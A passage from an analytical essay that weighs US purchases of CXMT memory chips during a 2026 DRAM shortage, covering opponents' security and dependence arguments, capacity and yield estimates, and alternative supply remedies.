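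The essay is more persuasive on dependence. Aqib expects the shortage to end around 2028, when SK Hynix and Micron have new plants running, and thinks buyers will then prefer the established makers' better chips. CXMT is at least three generations behind, according to the essay. It would struggle to catch up without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and export controls keep those machines from Chinese chipmakers. Aqib also thinks the established makers will always produce some conventional DRAM, because making these chips in bulk helps them perfect each new process before they use it for HBM.

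CXMT's costs support this expectation. Rolf Bulk of the research firm Futurum told CNBC that the company spends 20–30% more per bit than its larger rivals, according to *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready* (2026), a news article reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The difference hardly matters while CXMT's gross margin is near 90%, but it would matter a great deal if prices fell.

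Aqib concedes that customers may stay with CXMT anyway. Once a company has gone to the trouble of qualifying a supplier, it has little reason to switch, especially for cheaper products. Aqib calls this the most defensible objection but gives it less weight than the benefits.

#### How much the purchases would help CXMT

Aqib also accepts that US purchases would help CXMT. The revenue could pay for HBM research, and Apple's engineers would help CXMT make phone memory that is more reliable and performs better than the public specification requires. Some of those improvements would carry over to HBM. Aqib calls this help "a hard pill to swallow" but not decisive, because Chinese phone, PC and cloud companies already make similar demands of CXMT and the main obstacle to more advanced DRAM is technical rather than financial.

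CXMT's third-quarter results strengthen the point about money. Its revenue and margin imply a gross profit of about 106 billion yuan for the quarter. As long as CXMT can sell everything it makes, a US order mostly replaces a Chinese order at a similar price, so it adds little to that profit. The concern about engineering help is harder to dismiss. The value of that help depends on what Apple would ask for beyond what Chinese customers already request, and ChinaTalk offers no evidence on that.

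The essay also suggests that the purchases could slow China's progress in AI. Aqib expected CXMT to devote 20% of its capacity to HBM in 2026. The essay estimates that HBM becomes more profitable than conventional DRAM only when about 60% of the chips survive the step that adds their vertical connections. CXMT might not reach 40% before the end of the year, so it might devote only 15% of its capacity to HBM if it could make easy profits from US customers. But conventional DRAM is already extremely profitable for CXMT without US customers, so their orders would probably have little effect on this decision.

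Another suggested benefit is that chips sold to Americans would not be available to Chinese device makers, which would then order fewer processors from SMIC. That would require large US purchases, but Aqib's reassurance about dependence rests partly on purchases being small at first, so the US could not expect both this benefit and that reassurance in full.

#### Which limits Aqib prefers

The essay is inconsistent about limits. In the introduction, Aqib supports buying Chinese memory only for products sold in China, but in the conclusion ranks that option below broader permission. Aqib suggests that the US could allow purchases now and ban them after the shortage, or use tariffs and limits on the share of its memory a company may buy from CXMT.

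A temporary opening would conflict with Apple's request for assurance that the government will not turn against its supplier. Aqib, however, sees some advantage in keeping CXMT uncertain. A buyer that expected a ban in two years would have less reason to spend months qualifying the chips, and its threat to switch to them would be less credible.

### How a China-only limit would work

Evans expects most Apple customers to benefit from a China-only limit, because it would free other suppliers' chips from Apple's second-largest market.

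Suppose a phone maker wants to build 100 million phones, 20 million of them for China, but the established memory makers will sell it only enough memory for 85 million. If CXMT supplied the memory for all the phones sold in China, the company could build the other 80 million with the established makers' chips and have enough left for 5 million more. If CXMT could supply only 5 million phones, the company would still be 10 million short. Apple's position may be closer to this second case. *Trump weighs Apple China chip deal as CXMT runs full* (Yang, 2026) reported that CXMT's lack of spare capacity could leave Apple short even with political approval. The plan would also fail if the established makers responded by selling the company less.

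To keep the chips apart, the company would give CXMT's memory its own part number and approve it only for the Chinese version of the phone. The factory would store it separately. The machines that place chips on circuit boards would scan the label on each reel and stop if the part was wrong for that version. The factory would also record which batch of memory went into each phone, by serial number. Phone memory carries an electronic code that identifies its maker, so a final software test could catch any phone for the US market containing a CXMT chip.

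Repairs would need the same controls, or a replacement circuit board could put Chinese memory into an American phone. Travellers and resellers would still carry some phones across borders. PCs would be harder to control than phones, because many have memory modules that a reseller or owner can swap. A brand that lets its contractor buy the memory, as Acer and Asus reportedly did, would also have to rely on the contractor's records.

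The same system could support the broader limit that HP, Asus and Acer have adopted, which keeps CXMT memory out of the US but allows it everywhere else. That would free more of the established makers' chips for American products, but it would also put Chinese memory into devices in allied countries.

Either limit would be easy for the company to lift. The senators wrote to Apple that, after qualification, worldwide use would be "a single procurement decision away". This is broadly right, because the company would mainly have to approve the same part number for more versions. A government that wanted the limit to last would have to make it a condition of approval and have someone outside the company check the records.

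### What the buyers stand to gain

HP's results show a strong commercial motive for buying Chinese memory. Memory rose from 15% to 40% of the cost of a PC's parts in a year, according to Ehsan (2026) in *HP Earnings*.

Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026) reported that HP shipped 29% fewer PCs in the quarter to 31 October than a year earlier, but revenue from its PC division rose 14% to $11.8 billion. Revenue per PC therefore rose by about 60%, partly because HP sold more to businesses. The division's operating margin still fell from 5.8% to 3.0%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *HP (HPQ) Q4 2026* (2026), so its operating profit fell from about $600 million to $350 million.

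Apple has passed on more of its costs. In June it raised the starting price of the MacBook Neo from $599 to $699 and the price of a 128-gigabyte iPad Air from $599 to $749, Park reported. Apple can reasonably say that more memory would benefit its customers, but it would also benefit Apple, which could sell more devices or make more profit on each one.

A company like HP might use lower costs to restore its margin, so savings may not reach the families and offices that need computers, although ChinaTalk assumes they would. The savings may also be small. According to Evans, Chinese suppliers had not lowered their prices much, and Evans expected the chips to help Apple meet demand rather than make its products cheaper. Consumers would more likely benefit from fewer products being out of stock.

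Small US electronics companies, which the shortage hurts most, may gain the least from being allowed to buy Chinese memory. They have fewer engineers to spend months testing a new supplier's chips, and Aqib acknowledges that they would get much worse terms than Apple. Still, many buyers would take "anything they can get", Marcus Chen of the electronics distributor Fusion Worldwide told The Wire China in May.

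## The case for keeping Chinese memory out

Opponents of buying Chinese memory make three different claims, often together:

- China could use the chips to spy on or sabotage the devices that contain them.
- US companies could come to depend on chips that China might withhold.
- The purchases would strengthen China's chip industry, which has military customers and competes with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

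Each claim supports a different restriction. Keeping the chips in products sold in China would protect most Americans from any spying. It would do little to stop CXMT from getting stronger, because CXMT would get the same money and experience wherever the phones were sold. It would partly limit the risk of dependence, because a company that used CXMT memory only in its Chinese models would put only those models at risk if China cut off the supply.

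### The House letter

On 14 July 2026 two members of Congress wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. John Moolenaar is the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, and George Whitesides is a California Democrat. They asked the government to do three things, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026):

- tighten the Entity List restrictions on YMTC and speed up a review to add CXMT
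- forbid US people and companies to buy memory from either maker for AI systems, data centres, federal IT or critical infrastructure
- work with allies, particularly South Korea, Japan and the EU, to keep both makers out of allied supply chains.

The purchasing ban would also cover every other company on the Entity List or the 1260H List.

Moolenaar and Whitesides mostly argue that buying the chips would strengthen China's chip industry. They write that each purchase "will directly subsidize" the Chinese military's development of memory technology. They point to both makers being on US government lists and to military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. Under that policy, they say, all Chinese companies must cooperate with the military and the intelligence services. But this would apply equally to Apple's existing Chinese suppliers,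 so it doesn't explain why memory is a special case.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, gives more specific evidence of military links in its comments on the FAR Council's proposed purchasing rule. CXMT advertises products in China as "military-grade", according to FDD, and one of its subsidiaries does research with part of a state microelectronics institute. The Commerce Department put that institute on the Entity List in 2024 for developing chip technology for the military. CXMT also supplies Huawei, DJI and the surveillance camera maker Hikvision. FDD thinks YMTC has probably supplied the military through its former parent company, Tsinghua Unigroup.

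Much of FDD's evidence on CXMT comes from a December 2022 report, and FDD does not estimate how much of CXMT's revenue or research has a military purpose. CXMT denies the military links in its lawsuit. In *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs*, Wang (2026) connected the lawsuit with the company's attempt to use the shortage to expand abroad.

Moolenaar and Whitesides also expect Chinese competition to damage Western memory makers, as it did makers of solar panels and steel. They say state-backed companies sell at artificially low prices until their competitors cut investment or leave the market, and China then uses its customers' dependence to extract concessions. They argue that even a temporary switch to Chinese memory would cost the three established makers revenue they need for new factories.

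A temporary switch to Chinese memory would cost the established makers little now, because they can sell everything they make. It is also unclear whether CXMT's chips are cheaper. Seven senators told Apple in a letter on 29 July that CXMT's prices were in some cases higher than its competitors' (Office of Senator Schumer, *Letter to Apple CEO Tim Cook re PRC memory producers*, 2026). But Sobolik (2026), in *The Trump Administration Strikes a Big Blow to China's Chip Chain*, put the Chinese makers' prices as much as 15% lower "by some measures". Subsidised competition is a more plausible danger after the shortage, when the established makers will again have to compete for customers.

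The two representatives also argue that American companies that rely on CXMT would have a reason to help it improve and to lobby for looser controls on the machines it needs. Apple's request for an assurance about the Entity List supports this argument.

### Lutnick's statement

Lutnick publicly opposed Apple's plan a month after the letter. He told the Wall Street Journal on 14 August that there had to be "other solutions to the memory issue" than "great American companies using Chinese memory". *The US told Apple not to buy Chinese memory chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he replied "Plainly" when asked whether he had told Apple this directly.

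Neither Stanciuc nor The Standard's *Trump Administration urges Apple not to buy memory chips from China* quotes him giving a reason, so it is unclear which of the three claims he accepts. He did not announce a ban.

Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, told the Journal that "there isn't a lot of customization" in the iPhone's memory. Stanciuc concludes that Apple could buy the chips without an export licence. Khan's remark also weakens the opponents' argument that Apple would teach CXMT, because Apple would have less to teach if it mostly buys standard parts.

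Lutnick's position suits Micron, whose executives raised concerns about the Chinese makers with US officials, according to *팀 쿡 퇴임 앞두고 '中 메모리' 시험대…애플, 21일 답변해야* (박, 2026).

### Akhter's argument against a China-only limit

Akhter argues in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, that Apple's plan would do harm "even if every chip stays in China". Akhter is a lawyer at Microsoft, writing in a personal capacity, and acknowledges that Microsoft benefits from cheaper memory. Keeping CXMT out would therefore go against Microsoft's short-term interest, although Akhter also calls for more allied production, which would help Microsoft.

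The argument starts with the history of the DRAM industry, where downturns have repeatedly driven companies out. Ten suppliers held about 80% of the market in 1995. Six well-known companies have since left it, including IBM, Hitachi and Texas Instruments. Government aid did not always save weaker companies. Germany's Qimonda went into liquidation after several bailouts, and Japan's Elpida collapsed less than three years after receiving 30 billion yen of public money.

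Akhter thinks CXMT could survive a downturn that would badly hurt its competitors. The city of Hefei funded it when private investors would not, and it kept operating after losing $1.2 billion in 2024, a year when memory prices were rising. In the next downturn it could keep building factories and sell below cost. Micron, which has committed about $200 billion to US production, would have to answer to ordinary investors. Washington might then have to rescue Micron repeatedly.

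On this view, Apple would add credibility to the money CXMT already gets from the Chinese state. Akhter quotes a note in which analysts at the bank Citi called Apple's interest "a strong validation of CXMT's product reliability" and wrote that it changed the market's view of CXMT from a domestic substitute to a credible fourth global supplier. Other manufacturers might then trust CXMT's chips, and CXMT would find it easier to sell more advanced products, including HBM.

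Limiting the chips to devices sold in China would not prevent any of this. The senators made the same point to Apple, writing that CXMT's gains in revenue and reputation "would hold regardless of where the finished device is eventually sold". They also expected other buyers to follow Apple's example.

The argument that Apple's business would give CXMT credibility is stronger than the argument that it would give CXMT money. CXMT was already very profitable and raised $8.6 billion in its Shanghai listing in July, as 황 reported, so it hardly needs Apple's payments. But the Citi note also suggests that Apple gave CXMT some of this credibility just by considering its chips. Refusing to buy them now would not fully undo that.

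Akhter is too confident that CXMT "will dictate the pricing floor" in the next downturn. That depends on how much of any new losses the Chinese state would cover. Governments sometimes stop paying, as they did with Qimonda and Elpida. Hefei's record suggests more patience, though CXMT is now much larger and would be more expensive to support.

Like ChinaTalk, Akhter thinks CXMT has few chips to spare and concludes that the US would give up little by refusing them. But if supply is that limited, any US dependence on these chips would also be small at first.

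### Dependence on China

Apple already depends heavily on China for assembly, and Akhter uses its experience there as a warning. Apple was investing $55 billion a year in its Chinese supply chain by 2015, according to Patrick McGee's book *Apple in China*. Akhter lists several later occasions on which Apple gave way to the Chinese authorities or restricted its products there:

- In 2018 it moved mainland users' iCloud data and encryption keys to a state-owned operator.
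- In 2022 it limited open AirDrop sharing in China to ten minutes at a time, after protesters had used the feature to spread information.
- In 2024 it removed Western messaging apps from its Chinese app store on the day regulators ordered it to.

Apple has been moving some assembly to India and Vietnam to reduce this exposure. The move has been difficult. Foxconn, Apple's main assembler, recalled hundreds of Chinese engineers from its Indian factories amid reports of official pressure. Akhter fears that buying from CXMT would create the same problem for memory. The comparison has limits, because Apple built its assembly network over many years, while standard memory chips are fairly easy to replace if another maker has stock.

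Sobolik, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, is more worried about a sudden cut-off. China stopped exporting rare earths to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010 and has since restricted exports of gallium and germanium, metals with military uses. Sobolik thinks China could restrict memory next, and that it would have power over US computing if American AI infrastructure relied on CXMT and YMTC. That reliance would go far beyond anything Apple has proposed, since Apple wants the chips for consumer devices.

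FDD applies the argument to defence. It cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that Chinese companies will make nearly 40% of the world's foundational chips, the older and widely used types, within a decade. A single F-35 fighter contains tens of thousands of chips.

Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation told The Wire China how small purchases could lead to dependence on that scale. Buyers choose a subsidised supplier because it is cheap, and the domestic industry shrinks, leaving buyers with fewer alternatives. A laptop maker that gets a tenth of its memory from CXMT can probably replace it while Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are healthy, and would be in serious trouble only if they had cut back. The more alarming predictions about dependence therefore rely on Akhter being right about the next downturn.

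### Compromised devices

Sobolik and FDD argue most directly that the chips themselves could be dangerous. Sobolik warns that a foreign government could manipulate a memory chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, to steal data or sabotage American infrastructure. Storage drives run firmware but ordinary DRAM chips do not, so this warning applies more to YMTC than to CXMT.

FDD is concerned about backdoors in the chips themselves. It cites a warning from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center that chips made by foreign adversaries may contain hidden vulnerabilities. FDD thinks the danger is greater with chips made in China because the government there can compel companies to help its intelligence services.

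Both focus mainly on government and defence systems. Some US officials are also worried about phones and PCs, according to 황, who cites the New York Post. They fear that memory from consumer electronics could enter military supply chains and that China could use it for spying or cyberattacks in a crisis.

The other opponents rely much less on this claim. The senators asked Apple what data the chips or CXMT's staff could collect, but did not say the chips were unsafe. Moolenaar and Whitesides do not mention backdoors. Akhter writes that hardware "need not be compromised to create geopolitical leverage", so evidence that CXMT's chips were safe would not change that argument.

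### What the opponents would ban

| Who | Main claims | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Moolenaar and Whitesides | Dependence, stronger Chinese industry | A ban on purchases for AI systems, data centres, federal IT and critical infrastructure, plus tighter export controls |
| The seven senators | Dependence, stronger Chinese industry | A promise from Apple not to use the chips in any product |
| Akhter | Dependence, stronger Chinese industry | CXMT on the Entity List, and no assurances to its customers |
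| Sobolik | All three | The MATCH Act's limits on chipmaking tools |
| FDD | All three | A ban on federal purchases |

The House letter's proposed ban is narrower than some descriptions of it. Shilov reported that lawmakers wanted to ban exports of Chinese memory to the US. In its headline, the committee urged Lutnick to "hold firm" on a Chinese memory ban, though no general ban existed. Under the letter's wording, a company could still put CXMT memory in an ordinary laptop or phone, unless the government defined "AI systems" to include devices that run AI models. Senator Cotton's request in November to bar CXMT from the US market goes further and comes closest to an import ban.

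The purchasing ban also doesn't fit the letter's arguments well. A compromised chip could do the most damage in data centres and critical infrastructure, but Moolenaar and Whitesides mostly object to CXMT's growth, which sales of consumer devices would also support. Their request for cooperation with allies fits better, because it could affect computers with CXMT memory that HP, Asus and Acer sell outside the US.

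FDD proposes the narrowest ban, but it may well support wider restrictions, because it was commenting on a rule that covers only federal purchases. It broadly supports the proposed rule, including its liability protection for contractors that report banned chips.

The senators' demand is the broadest, since it covers Apple products sold anywhere in the world, but Apple can legally refuse it. Four of the seven senators represent Idaho, New York or Indiana, where their letter says memory makers are expanding. *Schumer Demands Apple Reject Chinese Military-Linked Chips*, from Schumer's office, presents the demand partly as a defence of jobs in upstate New York.

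Akhter and Sobolik would restrict what CXMT can buy instead of what it can sell. The MATCH Act, which Sobolik supports, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 36 to 8 in April, according to American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank. Akhter expects an Entity List entry to discourage CXMT's customers, even though it would not bind them. In 2022, Apple suspended a plan to buy YMTC's flash memory after the government listed YMTC. Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese DRAM maker, stopped production within five months of its listing in 2018, but SMIC and YMTC, which are also listed, have kept operating.

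China might retaliate, as it appeared to do in 2023 when it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. Akhter thinks China will act in its own interests whether or not the US lists CXMT.

None of these legal proposals would directly prohibit Apple from putting CXMT memory in iPhones sold in China, the plan that Akhter considers harmful. Opponents of the plan are relying on political pressure and on making CXMT a riskier supplier. To ease the shortage, Akhter, Moolenaar and Whitesides all want more American and allied production. Akhter suggests investment incentives, faster permits and long-term purchase commitments.

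## How much relief Chinese chips could bring

Akhter and ChinaTalk's writer, Aqib, disagree about buying from CXMT but agree that it has few chips to spare. Its spare supply depends on how many wafers it processes, how much memory each one yields, and how much of that memory Chinese customers have already claimed.

### How much CXMT makes

In August 2026 CXMT could process about 300,000 wafers a month, with about 100,000 at each of its two plants in Hefei and its one in Beijing, according to The Standard's *CXMT plans second chip plant in Beijing*. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate its monthly capacity at about 265,000 at the end of 2025. They expect it to reach 350,000 by the end of 2026, compared with about 385,000 for Micron, 595,000 for SK Hynix and 720,000 for Samsung.

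Some reports overstate CXMT's growth by comparing monthly figures with quarterly ones. TechSpot's *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers* (2026) implies eighteenfold growth, but the 40,000 is CXMT's monthly capacity in 2020, and the 720,000 is its output for a whole quarter at the end of 2025. That is 240,000 wafers a month, so CXMT grew about sixfold in five years.

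CXMT is building plants in Shanghai and Hefei and has discussed another elsewhere. Together these could double its capacity to more than 600,000 wafers a month once fully running. The Shanghai plant should start volume production in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. YMTC's third plant in Wuhan is due at about the same time, and about half its output should be DRAM, which customers would have to qualify from scratch. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to reach 420,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 and 500,000 by the end of 2028.

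Longer-range figures are more speculative. *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the research firm Citrini thinks CXMT could reach 950,000 wafers a month by 2030, and that CXMT is aiming for 30% of the DRAM market by then. Both outcomes depend on advanced chipmaking tools that CXMT has trouble importing.

Some of CXMT's new capacity will not help laptop makers because it will go to HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect that to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, partly because the Chinese government wants domestic memory for AI processors. On these figures, CXMT would add 235,000 wafers a month over the three years, 95,000 of them for HBM, and its conventional capacity would grow from 260,000 to 400,000.

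### How much memory it gets from each wafer

A CXMT wafer holds less memory than one from an established maker. DRAM makers call their recent generations of manufacturing process 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, and each fits more memory on a wafer than the last. The established makers are perfecting 1c. CXMT will make most of its 2026 output on a process equivalent to 1z, according to Wang and colleagues. Zuhair notes in *Can Chinese Memory Save Us From the Ongoing RAM Shortages?* that CXMT's chips are reportedly 40–50% larger than SK Hynix's for the same capacity. That means roughly 30% fewer chips from each wafer.

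More of those chips probably fail as well. In a mature 1z process, 85–90% of chips work. Wang and colleagues suspect that CXMT's share is lower, but they infer this from its thin profit margins in 2024 and 2025, which could also reflect the cost of starting up new factories.

CXMT therefore has a smaller share of the world's memory than of the wafers. Wang and colleagues estimate that it had about 13% of DRAM wafer capacity in 2025 but shipped only 9% of the bits. (They also give 11% for its 2025 capacity share, which would make the gap smaller.) They expect its share of bits to reach 12% in 2027. The bank Nomura is more optimistic and expects CXMT's share of DRAM output to rise from about 10% to 18% by the end of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker CXMT posts blistering 466% leap in Shanghai IPO* (2026).

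HBM widens the gap. Wang and colleagues model CXMT's yield for eight-layer HBM3 at about 25%, because only 35% of the chips survive production and 70% of the stacks survive assembly. Even before these losses, a wafer used for HBM produces less than a third as much memory as one used for conventional DRAM. If the government pushed CXMT to speed up HBM production, it would take a lot of memory from the conventional market to give Chinese AI companies fairly little.

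CXMT's technical lag raises its costs more than it limits what customers can do with its chips. *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (Zheng, Li and Liu, 2026) reports that the company's fastest phone memory runs at 10,667 megabits per second, the same as mainstream flagship parts from the established makers. In early tests, its DDR5 chips overclocked poorly, but few people who buy an office laptop will run the memory above its rated speed.

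CXMT's lag could matter more later. The company can probably reach the equivalent of 1a without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, as Micron did, but Wang and colleagues expect the process to be harder to design and manufacture. The investment research firm Morningstar sees the lack of EUV machines as the main limit on CXMT's progress in conventional DRAM.

### ChinaTalk's 25% estimate

Aqib compares wafer capacity to calculate that access to CXMT could add over 25% to the supply of conventional DRAM. ChinaTalk puts monthly capacity at 650,000–700,000 wafers for Samsung, 500,000 for SK Hynix and 340,000–500,000 for Micron. Using the midpoints of the ranges, the total is 1,595,000. Aqib assumes that 40% of this goes to HBM, which leaves 957,000 for conventional DRAM. CXMT has a capacity of 300,000 wafers a month and uses 20% of it for HBM. The remaining 240,000 is just over 25% of the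 other three companies' 957,000.

Two of these assumptions look wrong, in opposite directions. If CXMT gets about 30% fewer chips from each wafer, its output equals only 17–18% of the established makers' conventional DRAM. But CXMT uses much less than 20% of its wafers for HBM. Wang and colleagues' figure for the end of 2026 is about 9%, which raises the result to around 20%. Their estimate of CXMT's share of all bits implies a lower figure, about a tenth of the output of all other makers combined.

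The bigger problem is that CXMT already makes and sells these chips. Opening the US market would let American companies compete for them, but it would not increase world supply by 25%, and at first it would not increase supply at all. The calculation is better read as an upper limit on how much more conventional DRAM a company could choose from if it now buys only from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

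Aqib expects US companies to get much less than that, even if they offer more money. Some Chinese customers have long-term contracts, and CXMT would want to keep supplying others to preserve the relationship or please the government. Aqib thinks the government would intervene if Chinese companies couldn't get chips while American ones got all they wanted.

### What Chinese customers have already claimed

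CXMT's order book supports Aqib's caution. Tom's Hardware, citing DigiTimes, reports that customers have booked the company's output through the end of 2027. The internet company Tencent agreed to a $3 billion deal with CXMT in June. In July, CXMT signed a five-year agreement to supply ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, with more than $7 billion of server memory. Alibaba, also a major customer, owns nearly 4% of CXMT.

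The published contracts cover only a small part of CXMT's sales. ByteDance's contract is worth about $1.4 billion a year, and even if Tencent spent its $3 billion in a single year, the two would account for less than a tenth of the $50 billion in revenue that Wang and colleagues expect for 2026. Most of the demand for CXMT's output must come from other customers, especially phone makers. By July, CXMT's memory was in more than 30% of the Android phones sold in China, not counting Huawei's, and Zheng and colleagues' industry sources expected that share to approach 50% soon.

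CXMT could also sell far more memory in China than it makes. In a draft share prospectus, CXMT (2025) describes its capacity as far below domestic demand. It had a reason to stress this because it was raising money to expand, but Chinese device makers are also acting as if memory is scarce. According to ChinaTalk, SMIC has reported weak orders for processors because its customers don't expect to find enough memory to go with them.

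Foreign companies have some place in the queue for Chinese chips. DigiTimes reported that Dell, HP, Lenovo and Apple were ahead of smaller buyers. This is hard to reconcile with Nikkei's August report that PC makers could not book CXMT's chips beyond the current quarter. Perhaps the large foreign brands are the first to be offered any chips left each quarter, while Chinese customers hold the long-term contracts. Either way, a small US electronics company would be near the back of the queue.

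### How long qualification takes

A new customer also has to test and approve the chips. HP's tests of CXMT's memory took about half a year, which is a rough guide for PCs. Testing for servers probably takes longer, because server buyers want evidence of long-term reliability and consistent manufacturing.

A PC maker that started in December 2026 would therefore be ready around mid-2027. It might have to wait until 2028 for a large order if CXMT has really sold its output through the end of 2027.

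### A worked example

Suppose the world makes 100 units of DRAM, CXMT makes 5 of them, and a fifth of CXMT's output is available to foreign buyers. Those buyers would gain 1 unit, or 1% of world supply.

CXMT's share of DRAM revenue was 5% in the third quarter of 2025 and 9% a year later. If its share of volume is about the same, a fifth of its output would be 1.8% of world supply. But a fifth is a high estimate, because CXMT is fully booked. If foreign buyers got only 3% of its output, in line with their share of its 2025 revenue, they would have less than 0.3% of world supply.

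A 1% gain in total supply would still be useful to companies that make phones and PCs. A TrendForce analyst told Zheng and colleagues that servers account for 60–65% of the DRAM market. If that share holds for volume, all other devices get 35–40% of supply, and a 1% gain that went entirely to them would increase their supply by 2.5–2.9%. Wang and colleagues expect total supply to fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and by a low to mid-teens percentage in 2027, so the gain would not end the shortage.

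When a foreign company buys a unit that a Chinese company would have used, the world still has 100 units, so the Chinese company has to find another or build fewer devices. Suppose HP buys chips that would have gone to Lenovo. Lenovo still needs memory, so it offers SK Hynix more for chips that Dell wanted, and HP gains at Dell's expense. American companies as a group gain only if the Chinese companies that lose out can't replace the chips elsewhere.

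This weakens Aqib's estimate that access to CXMT could make price increases 5–15% smaller. The estimate is based partly on CXMT adding "more usable bits to the market", but the same essay says that every chip sold to an American customer is one that a Chinese customer doesn't get. That leaves the bargaining argument, which doesn't require any extra chips.

### New capacity

If CXMT opens a plant that makes 1 more unit, the world has 101. This helps US companies even if they never buy a Chinese chip, because the Chinese companies that use the extra memory compete less for memory from Samsung and Micron. This is already happening. One person at an AI server company in Shenzhen told Zheng and colleagues that the company used to buy its memory from Micron but had bought much more from CXMT in 2026. Micron can sell the chips this company no longer buys to other customers.

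Wang and colleagues forecast how much of the new capacity CXMT will provide, in thousands of wafers a month.

| Maker | Added in 2026 | Added in 2027 | Added in 2028 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT | 85 | 70 | 80 | 235 |
| Samsung | 15 | 50 | 110 | 175 |
| SK Hynix | 60 | 60 | 90 | 210 |
| Micron | 30 | 90 | 115 | 235 |
| CXMT's share of the four | 45% | 26% | 20% | 27% |

CXMT accounts for almost half of the wafers that the four companies add in 2026, when there are few other new plants. Its share of the added memory is smaller because it gets less memory from each wafer. Still, its expansion matters much more to world supply than the few chips that Americans might buy from it.

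American orders would probably do little to speed up that expansion. CXMT has plenty of money after its share sale, and in September it announced that it would invest another 35 billion yuan ($5.2 billion) in wafer testing and product development, according to Yicai's *CXMT to Invest USD5.2 Billion to Enhance R&D, Memory Wafer Testing Capabilities* (2026). Citrini thinks the main constraint is now access to equipment. Wang and colleagues add that CXMT can do little to expand faster than planned because factories take so long to build.

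Export controls could slow CXMT down. *Explainer-What is CXMT and how did it become China's DRAM champion?* (Baptista, 2026) reports that a US interagency committee has approved adding CXMT to the Entity List, but that the government had not acted on this by July. Nomura estimates that an embargo on equipment and materials could cut CXMT's profits in 2027 and 2028 by about a third. A ban on US purchases would leave world supply unchanged, but controls that delayed CXMT's new plants would reduce it, and American laptop makers would share the cost. Supporters of the MATCH Act may think the security benefit justifies this, but it would cost the economy more than refusing to buy the chips.

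### The established makers' factories

According to Wang and colleagues' figures, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron will together add 620,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028, more than two and a half times as much as CXMT. Most of that capacity will arrive late. CSIS reported in July that Micron's two new Idaho plants would not open before 2027, and that SK Hynix's new plants were unlikely to ease the shortage before late 2027. Samsung and SK Hynix also plan to spend more than $500 billion on four new plants in South Korea, two each. A new memory plant costs $15–20 billion, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*.

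New DRAM capacity may arrive more than six months sooner than Counterpoint Research had expected, according to the firm's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38*. The report forecasts that capacity will grow by 50% over 2026–28, close to the 46% growth that Wang and colleagues' figures imply for the four largest makers.

Much of this capacity is for HBM. Samsung plans to use its P4 expansion and its new P5 plant for HBM, according to ChinaTalk, and SK Hynix and Micron have similar plans. But a maker can switch a production line from HBM back to conventional DRAM fairly easily. It makes the chips with the same equipment and needs only different masks, the templates for the circuit patterns. However, its expensive HBM stacking equipment then sits idle.

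The three established makers could add more conventional memory than CXMT can, and sooner, by switching some production from HBM to conventional DRAM. Together they should have capacity for about 1.7 million wafers a month at the end of 2026. Switching 5% of that would provide 85,000 wafers a month, as much capacity as CXMT is adding in the whole year, and each wafer would hold more memory than CXMT's. Conventional DRAM is now profitable enough to make this tempting, but multi-year HBM contracts are an obstacle, and the makers might well sell the extra memory to cloud companies instead of PC makers.

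### What the industry groups want

The nine industry associations that wrote to the government asked for new supply and for existing supply to be divided differently. More production in the US and allied countries would increase the total, but a plant that a company agreed to build now would open too late to ease the current shortage. CSIS mentions one faster possibility, in which memory makers partner with chipmakers whose existing factories they could convert. It does not estimate how much memory this would produce or how soon.

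Reserving some existing output for consumer companies could work much faster, because nobody would have to build anything. It would also shift more memory than buying from CXMT would. If 5% of the memory that goes to servers went to makers of all other devices, those makers would have about 8% more. Cloud companies would be short by the same amount, and the government would have to override contracts, which run through 2029 in SK Hynix's case. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio has instead asked Lutnick to have the three makers put American demand first, which would move the shortage to other countries.

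The trade group SEMI objects to this kind of intervention. It told senior US officials that steering prices or production would worsen the shortage, according to *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling* (Constantin, 2026). SEMI represents the chip industry, including the established memory makers, who profit from high prices and would lose some freedom to choose their customers.

SEMI's argument against price controls is strong, because they would make new factories less profitable when the world needs more of them. Its argument is weaker against reserving a share of output for sale at market prices, since chipmakers would earn about the same and have a similar reason to expand.

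SEMI's proposals would mostly help its members. It wants the government to extend tax breaks for US production, leave companies free to sign long-term supply agreements, and give consumers tax credits to offset the higher prices of phones and laptops. Long-term agreements can encourage new capacity, because a maker with guaranteed customers takes less risk in building a plant, but they favour large buyers. The consumer tax credits would increase demand for devices without increasing the supply of memory, so much of the money would probably reach memory makers through higher prices.

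| Remedy | Effect on the world's conventional DRAM | Possible size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US purchases of CXMT's existing output | None | 1% of world supply changes hands in the example | About half a year to qualify for PCs, then a queue |
| CXMT's new capacity | Increase | 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028, excluding HBM | Under way, with Shanghai starting in 2027 |
| Established makers' new capacity | Increase | Up to 620,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028, with much of it planned for HBM | Mostly 2027–28 |
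| Switching lines from HBM | Increase | 85,000 wafers a month for each 5% of the three makers' capacity | No new factory needed |
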